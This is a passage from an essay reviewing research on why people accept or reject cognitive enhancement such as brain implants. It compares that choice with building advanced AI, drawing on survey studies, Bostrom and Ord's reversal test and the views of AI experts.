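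Pew could fill part of this gap by putting its brain-chip questions to the AI experts it already surveys. If the experts were as wary of the chips as the public is, their optimism about AI would probably reflect familiarity with their own field. If they favored the chips, their optimism might reflect a more general enthusiasm for new technology.

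## What makes people favour one route or the other

Psychologists have found signs of a general enthusiasm for new technology among the public. Interest in science fiction most reliably predicts that someone would accept an enhancement. But most of this research covers enhancement alone, so it doesn't show whether people who like enhancement prefer it to thinking machines.

### Who would use an enhancement?

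In *Who Wants to Enhance Their Cognitive Abilities?*, Grinschgl, Berdnik and colleagues (2023) asked 257 German-speaking adults, most of them young and well educated, how willing they would be to use each of eight enhancement methods, on a scale from 1 to 6. Participants were fairly willing to train their minds with memory exercises, video games or neurofeedback, in which people learn to control their brain activity by watching a live display of it. These three methods averaged 4.27. Drugs, electrical brain stimulation, gene editing, brain implants and mind uploading averaged 2.85. The researchers called these five methods "passive" because most of them need little effort from the user.

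Grinschgl, Kohlmeier and Neubauer (2026), in *Individual differences and motives for the acceptance of cognitive enhancement*, found a similar gap in two laboratory studies, with 203 and 197 people. In the second study, 90 percent said they would use memory training, 42 percent a drug and 23 percent a brain implant. The figure for implants is close to the 20 percent of Americans who told Pew they would want a brain chip. Researchers have failed to confirm that memory training makes people more intelligent, but the study described it to participants as effective, so they weren't necessarily overestimating it.

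The table shows how acceptance of the passive methods correlated with several characteristics. The 2026 studies left out uploading, and the second also left out gene editing.

| Characteristic | 2023 study | 2026, first study | 2026, second study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interest in science fiction | 0.27 | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| Being male | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.27 |
| Being older | −0.20 | −0.10 | −0.03 |
| Conscientiousness | −0.22 | −0.17 | −0.08 |
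| Measured intelligence | −0.01 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Own estimate of intelligence | −0.07 | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| Concern for purity | −0.09 | Not measured | Not measured |

Even the strongest of these links is modest. If interest in science fiction and acceptance both follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.3 means that about 60 percent of people with an above-average interest in science fiction are more accepting than average, compared with 40 percent of everyone else. In 2023, the characteristics in the researchers' final model together explained only 18 percent of the variation in acceptance of passive methods.

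Intelligence was barely related to how keen people were on the passive methods. Grinschgl and colleagues had considered that more intelligent people might want to improve further and that less intelligent people might want to catch up. If both were true, a simple correlation would miss the effects, so they also looked for curved patterns in the second 2026 study, but found none. More intelligent people were somewhat keener on training, with correlations from 0.14 to 0.29.

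Purity norms, which include valuing what is natural and decent, had no clear link with acceptance of passive methods in 2023. They were linked to lower acceptance of training, but not clearly so once the researchers accounted for age, personality and interest in science fiction.

Purity seems to matter more in opinions of mind uploading. *What makes people approve or condemn mind upload technology?*, by Laakasuo, Drosinou and colleagues, reports four studies with 952 participants, according to Kaj_Sotala's *Study on what makes people approve or condemn mind upload technology* (2018). People who cared more about purity, or who were more easily disgusted by sexual matters, condemned uploading more strongly. People who were anxious about death were more accepting, perhaps because they hoped an upload would outlive the body. Religious people were less approving in an American sample but not in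 a Finnish one, so the link Pew found between religion and opposition may depend on the country.

People familiar with science fiction were more accepting of uploading, and related research found the same for brain implants that improve thinking. Science fiction may make these ideas seem less strange, or people who already like new technology may choose to read it. *The shallow of your smile*, a study of devices that alter a speaker's voice, gives some support to the second explanation. Among its 303 participants, those familiar with science fiction were slightly more accepting of the devices, which don't make anyone smarter.

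Science fiction fans may like both brain implants and thinking machines more than other people do, if they are more comfortable with new technology in general. Suppose a fan rates brain implants at 4 out of 6 and advanced AI at 5, while someone who never reads science fiction rates them at 2 and 3. The fan rates implants two points higher than the other person does, but both prefer AI by one point. To explain why people favour one route, researchers would have to measure each person's opinion of both and study the difference between the two ratings.

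### The reasons people give

In the second 2026 study, people also explained their answers in their own words, giving 368 explanations for refusing a drug, brain stimulation or an implant. About 45 percent mentioned health risks, such as side effects or addiction, and 35 percent mentioned safety risks, such as losing control or having their data stolen. About 12 percent raised ethical concerns, including unequal access, and only 5 percent said enhancement was unnatural.

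Yet 63 percent of Americans told Pew that brain chips were "meddling with nature". The two groups were very different, and so were the questions. Pew offered that description as one of two choices, while the participants in Austria had to think of their own reasons. Many people may agree that enhancement is unnatural when someone suggests that to them, even though it isn't their first worry.

If health is the main obstacle, good safety data could change many minds. Some people who refused enhancement said they would reconsider if researchers had tested the method rigorously. Another expected to join in if enhancement became normal, "just so as not to be left behind".

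However, people don't always know why they dislike something, and a health risk may be an easy way to explain disgust. *Socio-technical context for insertable devices*, a review of research on devices that people put inside their bodies, describes disgust at such devices but notes that it doesn't generally extend to pacemakers, and that people once argued fiercely about eyeglasses. Disgust at brain implants might fade as that opposition did, but nobody knows yet.

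### Do enhanced people seem less human?

Castelo, Schmitt and Sarvary (2019), in *Human or Robot?*, found that people saw someone as less human, less capable of emotion and more like a robot if that person used a product to raise their mental abilities beyond the normal level. They did not react this way when someone used the same product to restore lost abilities. Castelo and colleagues consider this a key reason why consumers are reluctant to use such products.

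This is a problem for anyone who favours enhancement on the grounds that people would trust a smarter human more than a machine. Enhanced people could lose much of that trust if the public sees them as robots, even if their feelings and values haven't changed. The experiment measured how people seem to others, so it can't show whether enhancement would make anyone colder.

*Served by a Cyborg* (Hess, Mende and colleagues, 2024) came closer to comparing enhanced people with machines. Its online experiments tested how customers respond to shop and healthcare workers wearing devices such as exoskeletons or smart glasses. Customers responded differently to these workers than to either ordinary staff or other uses of technology in customer service. But workers can take these devices off, and serving customers is very different from designing a superintelligence.

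In a more direct experiment, researchers would show patients the same diagnosis and tell each one that it came from an ordinary doctor, a doctor with a brain implant or an AI model. Supporters of enhancement would have a good argument if patients trusted the doctor with the implant almost as much as the ordinary one, but the human route would lose one of its main attractions if they trusted that doctor no more than the AI.

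People also care which trait an enhancement would change. *Preferences for psychological enhancements* (Riis, Simmons and Goodwin, 2008) reports four studies on whether young, healthy people would take drugs to improve themselves. Participants were much more reluctant to change traits they saw as fundamental to who they were, such as social comfort, than traits such as concentration. This could make it harder to produce enhanced people who are kind as well as clever, because many people probably see compassion as part of who they are.

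People's reluctance to change fundamental traits was easy to alter. When advertising slogans presented a drug as enabling people to be themselves rather than enhancing them, participants were no more reluctant to change fundamental traits than less fundamental ones.

Riis and colleagues also found that people who thought an enhancement was morally acceptable were more likely to want it legalised, but not more willing to take it. Most of the Austrian results concern what people would use themselves, so they may be a poor guide to which route people want governments to support.

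### The reversal test

Some opposition to enhancement may come from status quo bias, which Bostrom and Ord (2006) define in *The Reversal Test* as an irrational preference for an option because it preserves the present situation. They cite a study in which Californian electricity customers chose among six combinations of price and reliability. Sixty percent of customers with reliable service and 58 percent of those with cheaper, less reliable service wanted to keep what they had. In each group, 6 percent chose the service the other group had.

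Bostrom and Ord propose a way to look for this bias in arguments about enhancement. Suppose Tom opposes a safe, cheap treatment that would make everyone slightly more intelligent, because he thinks people would become more competitive and invent worse weapons. The test has four steps:

1. Ask Tom whether it would be good to make everyone slightly less intelligent, since this might make them less competitive and their weapons cruder.
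2. If he says no, point out that he now believes any small change in intelligence, up or down, would make the world worse.
3. Ask him why the present level should be the best one. Average intelligence could have settled at many other levels, so it would be quite a coincidence if it had stopped at exactly the right place.
4. If he can't give a good reason, suspect that he prefers the present level because he is used to it.

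Tom may have a good reason. Bostrom and Ord accept, for example, that making everyone four inches taller would have little point, because clothes, buildings and vehicles suit people of today's height. They don't think this argument applies to intelligence. Schools might need new lessons, but they would have to adjust only once, and the benefits would be permanent. Tom might also argue that evolution has already found the best level of intelligence. They reply that evolution favoured people who had many surviving children in a world without books, where a bigger brain needed scarce food and made birth more dangerous.

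Bostrom and Ord also tell a story to address the drawbacks of change. A chemical that causes mild brain damage gets into the water supply, and nobody can remove it. Doctors use a permanent gene therapy to raise everyone's intelligence just enough to cancel the damage. Years later the chemical is about to disappear, which will leave everyone smarter than before the accident. Hardly anyone would want to poison the water again to prevent this. Bostrom and Ord conclude that if it is good to let people become smarter in this case, it would probably also be good to enhance them without an accident.

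The same questions are less effective against people who oppose superintelligent machines. Someone who opposes stronger AI might say they would also like AI to be weaker than it is today, which passes the test. Someone else might want to keep AI near its present level because it is already useful and people can still correct its mistakes, but might not be able to correct a superintelligence. That reason doesn't depend on being used to the present level.

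The water story is also less persuasive when applied to machines. Suppose a fault in computer chips is about to weaken every AI system, and engineers prevent this with a software update. If the fault later disappears with the update still in place, AI will become stronger. Removing the update would injure nobody, so a person who feared stronger AI could sensibly want to remove it. This suggests that the original story is persuasive partly because poisoning people horrifies us.

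It also isn't obvious what the status quo is for AI. AI would keep improving if developers were left alone, so keeping it at today's level would require a halt. Someone with a bias towards the status quo could therefore oppose either stronger AI or the laws needed to stop it.

Clarke (2016), in *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement*, argues that the reversal test is useful in fewer situations than Bostrom and Ord thought, and that they overlooked a way to defend a preference for the status quo. The most serious objection is that wanting to keep something isn't always a bias. Parents wouldn't exchange their daughter for a slightly cleverer or slightly less clever girl, because they love the child they have, even if they don't think her intelligence is ideal. Someone might feel the same way about humanity as it is. Bostrom and Ord would count such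 feelings among the consequences of a change, but they don't think that liking the present is enough to show that a change would be bad overall.

Bostrom and Ord also accept that the test is less decisive for very large changes, because a wide range of intelligence levels is more likely to include an optimal one. The test is therefore a much weaker challenge to someone who rejects superintelligence, whether human or machine, than to someone who rejects a gain of five IQ points. It also does not measure how common status quo bias is. In Pew's 2016 survey, support for brain chips fell as the gain grew, which fits status quo bias, but people may also have reasonably thought that bigger changes were riskier.

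### What decides an expert's choice?

The polls of AI researchers did not cover which route they preferred or why, so we mostly have to infer what shapes their choices. Four beliefs or interests seem likely to matter: how soon AI will arrive, whether human values come with a human brain, whether enhancement can be shared fairly, and what an expert's own field can build.

Expecting superhuman AI soon is a reason against choosing genetic enhancement, but not a decisive one. Yudkowsky and Soares expect AI to get there first if both routes are pursued, yet they favour enhancement once AI development has been halted. An expert's choice may therefore depend as much on whether a halt seems possible as on when AI would otherwise arrive.

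The closest thing to data on this is Tech Brew's report that researchers who considered AGI inevitable were more likely to want fast development. However, thinking AGI is inevitable is different from thinking it will come soon, and wanting AGI may make it easier to believe that nobody can stop it.

Beliefs about values seem to be a better guide to which route the writers favour. Millidge trusts AI to learn human values and argues against enhancement, while kh argues for it and trusts minds built like ours. But this pattern comes from a few people who chose to publish their views, and nobody has surveyed a larger group.

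In both Austrian studies that measured Machiavellianism, a tendency to manipulate others, people who scored higher were slightly more willing to use passive methods. This is a slight reason to worry that manipulative people might volunteer first, but the correlations were only 0.14 and 0.20, and they were no longer clear once the researchers allowed for other traits. We also can't infer much from them about embryo selection, because the parents decide and someone else grows up with the result.

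Of the beliefs that might sway people, concern about fairness has the best factual support, because price and ancestry already limit who benefits from embryo selection. But these facts are about enhancement and don't show what experts think. They are also a reason to favour machines only if the benefits of AI would be shared more equally, and Brynjolfsson fears the opposite.

Bostrom and Ord don't think unequal access is enough reason to reject enhancement. They ask whether the world would be better if the rich suffered slight brain damage, and whether it would have been better if nobody had learned to read back when only elites had the chance. They admit that the first question works only when it is about people who are already privileged. Making someone of average wealth and welfare either better or worse off would make society less equal, so a person who cares about equality could consistently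 oppose both.

Polls most strongly support the idea that experts favour what their own field can build. AI experts are far more positive about AI than the public is, and people at AGI conferences were much more likely than the most cited AI researchers to expect brain emulation to contribute to human-level AI. The 2011 Oxford poll found no difference between fields, but it was too small to rule one out. These results can't show whether people's fields shaped their opinions or their opinions led them to their fields.

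Yudkowsky, Dai and Benson-Tilsen are important exceptions, because all three came to enhancement from AI or computing. Benson-Tilsen became pessimistic about alignment by working on it, so knowing a field well can also make someone doubt what its researchers can safely build.

Many AI researchers may like both routes. In the first 2026 study, Grinschgl and colleagues found that people who enjoyed scientific and analytical work were more willing to enhance themselves, with a correlation of 0.18 for passive methods and 0.26 for training. The link with passive methods could be due to chance, because the researchers tested six kinds of interest. If that link is real and applies to professional scientists, a career in AI is little reason to think someone would oppose making people smarter.
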